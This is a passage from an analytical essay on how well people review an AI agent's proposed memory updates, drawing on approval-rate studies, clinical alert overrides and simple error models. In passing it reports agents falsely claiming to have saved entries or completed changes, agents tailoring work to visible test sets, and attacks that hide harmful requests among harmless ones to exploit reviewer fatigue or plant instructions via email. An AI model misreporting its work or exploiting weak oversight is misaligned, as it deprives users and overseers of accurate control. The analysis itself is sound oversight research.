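As with OpenClaw's scores, the problem is that t measures use, not whether the entry is still true. With η at 90 days and κ at 1, an entry naming Priya as Marta's manager has a freshness of 0.99 if the agent retrieved it yesterday, even though Priya has left. Marta's allergy, which the agent hasn't looked up for a year, has a freshness of 0.02. It would be better to give each of these facts a date for asking Marta again, since some facts, such as a manager's name, change much more often than others.

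### Sound entries that do harm together

Marta might approve "When declining a meeting, give the reason" in April and "Marta works nights from Monday to Thursday, and her flat is empty then" in June. Each update is reasonable on its own, but together they may lead the agent to tell a stranger who asks for a call on Tuesday evening that nobody will be at home.

The two entries don't contradict each other, so SSGM's check would accept them. To catch the problem, Marta would have to think of the April entry while reading the June one. Hermes Agent's two memory files hold up to about 25 entries, which makes 300 possible pairs, and some harmful combinations may involve three entries or more. Reviewing the whole store at once makes a bad pair easier to see, but the reviewer still has to imagine a situation in which the entries apply together.

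Nous Research warns against running two agents from the same Hermes Agent folder, because each builds on the other's entries until their shared memory contains things that neither agent nor the user would have written.

### Saves that never happened

When a model claims to have saved something but has not tried to, there is no update for the user to review, so Nous Research tells users to look for the entry in the memory file. The entry may also be missing because the user has turned memory off, in which case the model can still reply that it will remember. Each profile also has its own memory, so a fact saved at the command line may be missing from the Telegram bot if the two use different profiles.

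The program can also fail after a real approval. Shore's assistant suggested weekly changes to his habits, and some suggestions used a habit's old name after he had renamed it. When he approved one of these, the assistant showed a green tick and marked it as done without changing anything, because the code never checked whether it had found the habit. The assistant now tells him that it can't find the habit and leaves the suggestion pending.

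## How carefully people read what they approve

Approval catches an error only if someone reads the proposal. Marta would reject "Marta is vegetarian" if she read it, but she may miss it when she approves six proposals on her phone while getting off a bus. Most of the evidence on how closely people read comes from coding agents, which ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Judging a shell command is different from judging a statement about yourself, so these results only partly apply to memory updates.

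### One dangerous command in a routine session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor. They responded to permission prompts while coding in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

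The catch rate is the share of bad proposals that a reviewer rejects or corrects. The testers blocked 143 of the commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automatic classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so the rest of this table can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
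|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. Of the 116 it allowed, they blocked 6, about 5%. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943.

The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue probably explains part of the drop, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's position in the session was random.

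### What the testers had to lose

The testers were not working on their own projects, and approving a bad command would have had no consequences for them. This probably made them less careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Three interviewees said they pay less attention when the agent works in a controlled environment. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, 82% were more willing to grant a request in such an environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. A tester who approved a destructive command in a disposable environment may have correctly judged that it didn't matter.

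Other features of the study should have made the testers more careful than usual. They knew they were being evaluated, and the command was meant to be clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes are subtle. Anthropic doesn't list the commands, though, so outsiders can't judge how clear the danger was. The testers also may not all have been able to recognise it. They are described as "professional testers" in the article, but as "paid developers" in a chart caption reproduced by Willison (2026), a blogger who follows coding agents.

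A more serious gap is that Anthropic doesn't report the testers' false rejection rate, the share of good proposals they rejected. A tester who rejected every seventh prompt without reading any would have had about a 14% chance of blocking the planted command, close to the rate the testers achieved. So we can't tell from the catch rate alone how many of the 143 testers noticed the danger.

Anthropic published the results to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans from August 14. A poor score for manual review supported its argument. Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also asked for independent confirmation of the announcement's claim about attacks hidden in content the agent reads.

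Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026, in which users had something to lose. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This makes it less likely that the artificial setting alone explains the testers' results. But users choose their own mode, flagged sessions are not typical, and a model graded the harm, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

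The study measured what people usually do, and a careful person may do much better. Anthropic conceded in its earlier account of auto mode that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action by hand. The 13.6% figure shouldn't be applied to other settings. Still, 910 of 1,053 people approved a command that should have alarmed them, and low stakes are unlikely to explain all of those approvals.

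### What a high approval rate shows

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the company put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were clicking by reflex.

They may well be, but the approval rate can't show it. Suppose a share b of proposals are bad, the reviewer's catch rate is c and the false rejection rate is f. The approval rate is then 1 − bc − (1 − b)f. These two invented reviewers both approve 97% of what they see:

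| | Bad proposals (b) | Catch rate (c) | False rejection rate (f) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 3% | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| Inattentive reviewer | 3% | 13.6% | 2.7% | 97% |

The careful reviewer lets no bad proposals through, while the inattentive one lets through about 26 bad ones in every 1,000 proposals and rejects mostly harmless ones. If Marta approves 97 of her agent's next 100 memory entries, she may have a good agent or she may have stopped reading. Telling a careful reviewer from an inattentive one requires knowing which proposals were bad, so a study with planted commands is useful despite its faults.

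The rise from 93% to 97% is equally hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, or the models may have made fewer bad requests.

Users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans, a far higher rate than for single commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans, which is plausible because plans appear less often and are written in ordinary language. But users can also reject a plan that contains no mistake, because they prefer a different approach or have thought of something to add. Little work is lost if they do, since the agent hasn't started. So the figure doesn't mean that 39% of plans were wrong, or that people read plans thirteen times as carefully as commands.

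A survey of 203 developers supports the view that people object mostly when an agent has misunderstood what they want. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. Of those surveyed, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 51% said it had changed more than they asked, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. A plan shows the user how the agent understands the task, which a command such as `git reset --hard` doesn't.

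A user can also refuse a single command without stating the real objection. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued with another approach. The person couldn't tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals. The researchers conclude that users need separate ways to refuse one action and to rule out a whole approach. The same applies to memory. When Marta rejects "Decline morning appointments without asking", she may dislike the wording, or she may not want the agent to make any rules about her mornings.

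### Permissions that stop the questions

The approval rate covers only the prompts that people still see, and many users have chosen to see fewer. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

Some of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. It isn't clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

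Sixty-two percent of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or turned on the mode that bypasses permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

People write such rules partly because they see too many prompts and partly because many prompts don't tell them enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. Reading that prompt carefully tells the user little more than skimming it, so they may reasonably decide it isn't worth the effort.

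Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. People told the researchers they had clicked through familiar prompts because they were tired or had a deadline. An agent that learned from those clicks would infer that its user was happy to allow the action.

The closest equivalents for memory are leaving Hermes Agent's approval gate off and approving all pending proposals at once. Anthropic's figures cover only shell commands, so they don't show how many people would do either with memory.

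### Careful people who don't read prompts

People who carefully check the work an agent produces may still not look closely at the actions they approve along the way. In a survey of developers by Wu and colleagues, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The rate was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

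Knowing about the risks didn't make developers more careful either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness, but a warning about bad memories is unlikely to make users much more careful.

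Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to private data. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The result is encouraging for memory designs that show the old entry beside the new one, although a survey can't establish that inspecting diffs caused the closer review.

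People may also overestimate their own care. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. Yet in answer to a separate question, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar.

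### Confident and wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests without looking for other evidence. It can affect people who are paying attention, because they look at the suggestion but don't question it.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that made a check fail, or code with a defect that passed all the checks. Participants readily noticed the defects that caused a visible failure, but they often missed the silent ones and remained highly confident. Some made only general checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

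Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several did not realise they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, which for one was a citation to an article that didn't exist. Others said they kept approving actions and asking for fixes without thinking about the content, which might have looked like supervision in a log of their clicks.

A false memory entry almost never triggers an error. When Marta's agent stored the rule about ten o'clock, no test failed and no error appeared. To catch the mistake, she would have had to compare the entry with her own recollection, and a confidently worded entry can easily replace a vague recollection. This is another reason to show the draft right after the conversation, as Augment Code does.

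### Errors that seldom appear

People are more likely to miss something they are searching for if it is rare. Psychologists know this rare-target effect from visual search tasks, such as screening airport luggage. After hundreds of harmless bags, "nothing here" has almost always been the right answer, so the screener stops looking sooner and needs stronger evidence before raising an alarm. This is different from fatigue and can affect well-rested people too.

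The conditions in Anthropic's study favored such an effect, because there was one dangerous command among possibly dozens of ordinary ones. The testers also didn't know to look for anything. The effects of rarity and fatigue are hard to separate in this study, since a tester who had seen 50 harmless prompts was both more tired and more used to them.

If the effect also applies to memory proposals, Marta will catch a smaller share of bad entries as her agent improves. She expects mistakes and looks for them when one entry in five is wrong, but she has little reason to suspect the next entry when only one in 100 is. The agent's memory may still end up with fewer errors, because the agent drafts fewer, but her approval will add less protection than before.

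### What doctors do with warnings

Hospitals have had a similar problem for longer with prescribing software, which displays an alert when a new drug may interact badly with another. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Phansalkar and colleagues in which doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. It also describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to produce 75% fewer alerts, and staff accepted the new version better.

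According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts out of habit and so overlook the ones that could prevent harm.

An override, like an approval, can be a considered decision. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, examined 7,098 alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 92.2% of them. The most common reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%). Another was that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27%). In those cases the alert may have worked even though the doctor kept the prescription, but a doctor in a hurry could also have picked either reason without meaning it.

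More selective alerts can have much lower override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about certain painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts, or 37%. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had a record of taking such a drug before, but only about 4% of the rest, which suggests that they were using what they knew about the patient. The overall rate stayed between 34% and 40% in each year from 2020 to 2024, so there was no sign that doctors became steadily more careless.

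Designers should worry that memory proposals, unlike medical alerts, come with no warning that something may be wrong. The user has to think of any objection. If doctors override most explicit warnings about drug interactions, people may be even quicker to approve a memory proposal.

### Statements about oneself

The 1,053 testers judged shell commands, and people might do better with sentences about their own lives. The nearest evidence is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping, with every action described in plain language. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

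In one group, 34 people approved or denied every action. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. They took about eight seconds per action on average.

That catch rate is more than four times the one in Anthropic's study, but the two studies differ in almost every way, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the wording. Yan's participants read plain sentences instead of commands, and there were only 18 of them. More than a third of the actions were bad, so the rare-target effect would have been weak. The day was also fictional, and the participants knew the assistant's task only from a description. People judging facts about themselves would know more about what they were checking.

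Only 21% of the participants approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, but 88% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, though nobody had asked for one. The second result may matter more for memory, because most memory entries, such as "User does not take appointments before 10:00", also sound helpful and harmless.

Another group of 35 first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and "allow" for only 10. That is far more cautious than Claude Code users are with shell commands, perhaps because Yan's participants hadn't yet experienced being asked. Even so, when asked, they approved 67% of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything case by case. The comparison is imperfect, because people in the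 rules group saw only the actions that their rules hadn't already allowed or blocked.

Other evidence on memory is indirect and mixed. People seem protective of personal information. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 59% said they would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information, so a proposal to store the door code at Marta's mother's flat might well get her attention. People also readily object when an agent misunderstands what they want, as the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey did, and many bad memory entries are such misunderstandings.

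People pay more attention to requests that look dangerous. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. Saving a memory also writes to a file, but to the user it looks like taking a note. People interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues accepted work more readily when the stakes seemed low, and a bad memory may not cause harm until weeks later. People are therefore probably better at recognising a false statement about themselves than a dangerous command, but less inclined to look for the false statement. Neither Anthropic nor Yan tested memory proposals, so this remains a guess.

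### When people review less and little seems to break

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The study counted pull requests, bundles of code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they join the main program. The average active developer submitted 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026.

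The number of reviewers didn't keep up, and the load on each one doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, while people continued to approve about half without commenting. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

But He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that the company accepted fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid earlier changes also fell slightly. This is evidence against the idea that an organisation gets into trouble as soon as people read less.

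This result doesn't show that the reviewers' reading was unnecessary. The acceptance rate is a poor measure of quality when reviewers may have become more lenient, since a team that approved everything would score 100%. Automated review may also have caught errors that people would otherwise have found. People undo a change only after noticing a problem, so counting undone changes misses slow or hidden damage. He et al. say that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

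People have fewer ways to discover a mistake in a personal agent's memory than a mistake in code. When bad code breaks a product, customers complain and a colleague looks for the cause. Someone who judged the memory of Marta's agent by how many changes she undid that spring would have thought it was perfect.

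## How many proposals one person can check

The number of wrong entries that reach an agent's memory depends on how many proposals the agent drafts, how often they are wrong, and how carefully the user reads them. A simple model shows how much each factor matters.

### From proposals to stored errors

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Proposals the agent drafts per day |
| e | Error rate: the share of proposals that are wrong |
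| h | Catch rate: the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects |
| f | False rejection rate: the share of good proposals that the reviewer rejects |

The agent drafts N·e wrong proposals a day. The reviewer misses a share 1 − h of them, so N·e·(1 − h) wrong entries go into memory. Of the good proposals, N·(1 − e)·(1 − f) get in. The wrong share of the stored entries is therefore:

e(1 − h) / [e(1 − h) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

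Without review, this share would simply be e. Two lines of algebra show when review brings it below e:

1. The share is less than e if 1 − h < e(1 − h) + (1 − e)(1 − f).
2. Subtracting e(1 − h) from both sides leaves (1 − e)(1 − h) < (1 − e)(1 − f), which is true only if h > f.

Human approval makes an agent's memory more reliable only if the reviewer rejects bad proposals at a higher rate than good ones. A reviewer who rejects every seventh proposal without reading it leaves the agent with a smaller memory that is just as unreliable.

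### A day with 20 proposals

Suppose Marta's agent drafts 20 proposals a day, 10% of them are wrong, and she rejects 5% of the good ones. Each day she then reviews 2 bad proposals and 18 good ones, and how many bad ones she approves depends on her catch rate.

| Catch rate | Wrong entries stored per day | Wrong share of stored entries | Wrong entries stored in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.4 | 2.3% | 12 |
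| 13.6% | 1.73 | 9.2% | About 52 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 10% | 57 |
| No review | 2 | 10% | 60 |

Anthropic's testers caught a dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and roughly 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. If Marta caught only 13.6% of wrong proposals, her review would achieve very little. It would achieve even less if she also rejected more good proposals. If she rejected 13.6% of them (f = 13.6%), the share of approved proposals that are wrong would be back at 10%.

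With the rates from Yan's study of the simulated assistant (h = 59.6% and f = 5.9%), Marta would store 0.8 wrong entries a day, and 4.6% of her stored entries would be wrong. Both figures are probably too low, because bad actions were much more common in that study.

The 30-day totals count every entry added to memory, including those the agent later removes to make room. With an 80% catch rate, Marta would approve more than 500 entries in a month, but Hermes Agent's two files hold about 25 at most, according to Nous Research. If the remaining entries are typical, her full files would contain 0.6 wrong entries on average, or 2.3 with a catch rate of 13.6%.

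Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting good proposals. Marta rejects 27 of them in 30 days, and one could record her allergy. When an agent rarely makes mistakes, these false rejections can do more harm than the mistakes a reviewer misses. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) compares several automatic rules for accepting memory updates. One language model's 114 proposals did no new damage under any rule, but a strict rule blocked some correct updates, and the average loss, a score for errors in memory, rose from 0.013 to 0.018. Similarly, in the model above, there are no bad entries to catch when e = 0, so every rejection removes a good one.

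### How realistic the 10% is

The true error rate for a personal agent's proposals is uncertain. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes an audit of what Hermes Agent and another agent, OpenJarvis, stored after processing past conversations. When a stored entry came from an agent's suggestion that the user had never acknowledged, it presented the suggestion as confirmed 86% to 100% of the time. If Marta's agent suggests a hotel and she changes the subject, its memory may later list the hotel as her choice.

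That figure covers only one kind of entry, so the overall rate could be much lower. In *MemoProAgent* (2026), 32 trained annotators checked reminders that a program had drafted from video and a user's memory. In 7% of their judgments, the reason for the reminder did not hold up. But the annotators were checking someone else's reminders, and people might be stricter about their own.

N is also uncertain. Gemini CLI limits how often it rereads old sessions, and Google says many runs produce no drafts, so its users may see far fewer than 20 proposals a day.

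### Ten minutes a day

Suppose Marta needs 45 seconds to read a proposal, think back to the conversation and decide. Twenty proposals then take 15 minutes, and 200 take two and a half hours.

If she has only ten minutes a day, she clears about 13 of the 20 proposals, and her queue grows by nearly 7 a day. After 30 days, 200 proposals are waiting. If she works through them in order, on day 30 she is reading proposals from day 20, so an entry about "this week" is out of date before she sees it.

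*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to patent offices, courts and academic journals. Proper review is possible only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of submissions, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' available time. If submissions keep growing, extra time helps only for a while. Marta could double her ten minutes to 20, which would be enough for 26 proposals a day. But if her agent's output grew by 30% a year, a rate Naito uses as an example, the queue would start growing again after just over a year. Unlike a patent office, which can't easily tell the public to apply less often, Marta can tell her agent to draft less.

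She could also get through all 20 proposals in her ten minutes by spending 30 seconds on each, but her catch rate would probably fall. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours for each application. These examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

### What people have measured

No published work seems to measure how long people take to review a memory proposal or what share they accept. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a common format for agent memory in which a person can approve each change after seeing a diff. The agent can't recall a pending entry until the person approves it. The evaluation reports that the software takes a median of 38 milliseconds to save a memory, but not how long a person takes to review one.

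The closest study is *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its system proposes memory entries while a developer works with a coding agent, and the developer approves, edits or dismisses them. In the experiment, 132 people built two web applications over four sessions. A third used MemoSync, a third had automatic memory, and a third shared a text file with the agent.

MemoSync's users took an average of 25 actions to control the memory, such as approving or editing an entry, and another 70 to inspect it. The study took about 131 minutes, so they took a control action roughly every five minutes. Even so, they didn't report a higher workload than the other groups, and the researchers detected no difference in the time spent on the tasks. The content of MemoSync's entries was, on average, an 88% match for what users wanted stored, compared with 78% for automatic memory.

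Approval may explain only part of these encouraging results, because MemoSync also showed people which memories the agent was using and checked afterwards whether it had followed them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these features. The reported results don't include a catch rate. People may also tolerate frequent questions for two paid hours but not for months. When nine developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week, some wanted fewer confirmations. One thought the system should store a stated preference for a naming style without asking for confirmation.

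Yan's participants took about eight seconds per action. At that speed, Marta could clear 75 proposals in her ten minutes and have no queue. But the participants had no memories of their own to search and no logs to open.

### When the queue outgrows the reader

Marta's agent drafts 600 proposals in 30 days. She reads 400 of them and catches 80% of the errors in those. The table compares three ways of handling the 200 she doesn't read, assuming errors are equally common in both groups.

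| Rule for the backlog | Wrong entries stored | Good entries stored | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread proposals expire | 8 | 342 | 2.3% |
| Marta approves them all at once | 28 | 522 | 5.1% |
| A full queue blocks new proposals | 8 | 342 | 2.3% |

Approving the backlog in bulk adds 180 good entries and 20 wrong ones. Those 20 would account for most of the errors in a month of otherwise careful review. In Hermes Agent, bulk approval is also the easiest way to clear the backlog, because it takes one command, `/memory approve all`.

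Expiry keeps memory as accurate as Marta's reading of the proposals, but it discards 180 good ones. Some will come up again in later conversations, though a fact she mentions once a year probably won't.

Blocking produces the same totals as expiry if the queue has room for only a few proposals. With blocking, though, nothing Marta needs to read is more than a day or two old, and the agent can return to the skipped logs later if it records which ones it has not processed. Programmers already use this method for software queues. In an example from *Buffered (fire-and-forget) writes*, a guide from the database company Neo4j, the program accepts up to 200 pending memory writes and then makes any new one wait until there is room. Neo4j prefers this to losing writes silently. But software usually clears its queue quickly, whereas Marta might go on holiday for two weeks. Blocking should therefore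 stop only the reflection pass, so that the agent can still do its other work.

### When the catch rate depends on volume

The model treats h as fixed, but people probably catch a smaller share of errors as the number of proposals rises. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every error up to a certain number of requests. Beyond that limit, the share caught falls by two percentage points with each request, to a minimum of 20%. If the limit is 25, the reviewer catches half of the errors around the 50th request and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

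This reviewer would let no errors through on a day with 20 proposals. On a day with 200, there would be 20 errors, and the reviewer would let about 12 into memory. The number of errors reaching memory therefore grows much faster than the number of proposals.

Turan tested the simulated reviewer on 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately difficult. When the reviewer checked every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it checked only the 64% of actions that a program rated riskiest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, even though some ran without review. An attacker could also exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding a harmful request among harmless ones. This attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless requests and a program that sent most of them to the reviewer. These results follow from the fatigue Turan assumed, which he didn't measure in people.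 He also notes that a real reviewer makes mistakes even when fresh.

### Editing and later correction

Reviewers can correct a proposal instead of rejecting it. With a catch rate of 80%, Marta finds 1.6 errors a day. If she corrects half of them, she gains 0.8 useful entries a day, while the wrong share falls only from 2.3% to 2.2%. The main benefit of editing is therefore to keep information that rejection would lose, and the same is true of accepting only part of a proposal. In *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, 67 proposals improved memory under a rule that could keep the sound parts, compared with 48 under a rule that rejected the whole proposal if any part failed.

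People also correct entries after approving them. If Marta fixes a share c of the wrong entries in memory each day, their number levels off at N·e·(1 − h) / c. With c = 5%, it levels off at 8 wrong entries if the catch rate is 80%, and at about 35 if it is 13.6%. This assumes that she is equally likely to notice every error, but she had no reason to suspect the rule about ten o'clock.

### Giving the minutes to the worst errors

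Counting wrong entries gives a mistake about Marta's favourite font the same weight as a mistake about her allergy. If each proposal is instead weighted by d, the harm it would do if it were wrong, the expected harm from a day's proposals is the sum of e·(1 − h)·d, where h = 0 for any proposal she approves without reading.

Suppose one of the 20 proposals has a weight of 100, three have a weight of 10 and the other 16 have a weight of 1. Each has a 10% chance of being wrong, and Marta approves in bulk whatever she hasn't read.

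| What Marta reads | Time | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 minutes | 14.6 |
| 13 proposals, regardless of harm | About 10 minutes | 7.0 on average |
| The four with the highest weights | 3 minutes | 4.2 |
| Those four and nine others | About 10 minutes | 3.5 |

Spending three minutes on the right four proposals reduces expected harm more than spending ten minutes on an arbitrary 13. Reading nine minor proposals after those four reduces it by only another 0.7. Marta would do better to spend the remaining seven minutes opening the logs behind the first four. If that raised her catch rate for them from 80% to 95%, the expected harm would fall to 2.3, even if she read none of the 16 minor proposals.

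When proposals differ in length and reliability, she can rank them by e·h·d divided by the minutes each takes to check. A proposal that is probably right can still rank first. "Marta has no drug allergies" may have only a 2% chance of being wrong, but with a weight of 500 it deserves more attention than a doubtful entry about fonts.

The weights are hard to choose. Turan gives a weight of 1 to asking the reviewer a needless question and 5 or 50 to missing a dangerous action, but he chose those numbers himself. He also had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. It labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe in one role and only 45 in another.

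Marta might have given "User does not take appointments before 10:00" a weight of 1 because it looks like a note about her diary, but she lost a clinic appointment because of it. It may be better to weight an entry by what the agent can do with it than by its subject. Marta will see the wrong font if an entry about fonts is wrong, but she may never hear from people if an entry lets the agent turn them away on her behalf.

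## Ways to reduce what a person must read

Marta can make better use of her ten minutes a day if weak proposals never reach her and she can safely leave some of the others unread. A developer can filter drafts before they enter the pending store, save minor ones without asking her, have a second model do part of the reviewing, or save changes first and let her correct them later. All of these methods leave some errors where Marta is unlikely to look, so we need to know which errors each one lets through.

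### Checks before the queue

The simplest filter removes duplicates. If Marta complains three times about unwanted summaries, her agent may draft three proposals. *Make your Operator agent self improving with OpenClaw*, a guide from a company that offers OpenClaw agents, describes a scheduled review in which the agent merges such corrections into one rule. Marta would then read one rule instead of three proposals.

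A program can safely drop exact repeats, but dropping near repeats is risky. "Marta takes appointments before 10:00" and "Marta never takes appointments before 10:00" are worded almost identically, so a program that compares wording could discard a correction as a copy of the mistake. Showing the two together would be safer.

A developer can also require every draft to include a quotation from the log. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a similar rule for GitHub's programming assistant. When Copilot stores a fact about a project, it lists the lines of code that support it. For example, if three files must contain the same version number, the memory gives the file and line of each copy. GitHub instructs later agents to open those lines before they use the memory, and to store a corrected version if the code contradicts it.

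To test this, GitHub planted false memories whose references led to irrelevant or nonexistent code. GitHub reports that agents consistently found the contradictions and corrected the memories, but it doesn't say how many cases it tried. In a trial with real users, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memories and 83% when it didn't. That trial compared memory with no memory, so it can't show how much the references contributed.

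A program could search Marta's messages for the quoted words and discard the draft if they aren't there. This would remove invented facts and suggestions from the assistant that she never took up. Her night-shift entry would pass, because the message behind it is in the log, but the quotation would at least show her the words that the entry left out.

GitHub argues that stored information is hard to find but easy to verify. That is more true of code than of people, because an agent can open a file to see what the code does today, but it can't tell from a message Marta sent in March whether what she said still holds.

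A program can also test procedures before anyone reads them. A new skill for filing expense claims could run on last year's receipts, in a copy of the system that submits nothing, and a program could compare the results with the claims Marta filed. This would remove skills that don't work, but a faulty skill can pass if the test cases never reach the faulty step. For example, if all her past claims were under £150, the test would miss a change that raised the limit for automatic submission from £200 to £2,000.

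An agent that can see the test cases may also tailor its work to them. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents wrote programs for Quran recitation data and could see the set used to score them. OpenAI's Codex averaged about 0.007 over three runs and Claude Code about 0.078 (lower is better). Such scores could come from memorised answers, so the researchers counted the identifiers written directly into each program and found none in Claude's. A simpler precaution would be to let Marta's agent draft the skill from the January to September receipts, then test the skill on receipts from the rest of the year.

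Finally, a developer can cap the number of proposals per day. Marta could review 13 in her ten minutes. At a catch rate of 80%, a cap of 13 would reduce the number of wrong entries stored from 0.4 to about 0.26 a day, but the seven discarded proposals would include about six good ones. The program therefore needs a good way to choose which proposals to show. OpenClaw's scores reward frequent use, so they would be a poor way to judge an allergy. The cap should also count facts instead of proposals, or the agent could get around it by combining four facts in one entry.

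Filters may also make reviewers less likely to catch the remaining errors, which are rarer and probably less obvious. Suppose a filter removes one of the two bad proposals in Marta's daily 20. If she still catches 80% of errors, an average of 0.2 wrong entries a day get through instead of 0.4. If her catch rate drops to 60%, 0.4 get through again, and the filter has saved her a little time without making the memory more accurate.

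### Saving notes at once and holding rules

In the Operator guide, the agent immediately writes each correction to a log called `lessons`. It needs the user's approval to move a lesson into the long-term memory file, which OpenClaw loads into later conversations. A stray remark, or an instruction hidden in an email, can therefore stay in the log without becoming a standing rule.

However, the guide implements this gate as a prompt, so it has the same weakness as any gate made of text. The prompt tells the agent to add durable lessons to its long-term memory, but to wait for the person's approval when a lesson would "meaningfully change how you behave". The model that drafted the lesson therefore also decides whether it matters enough to ask about.

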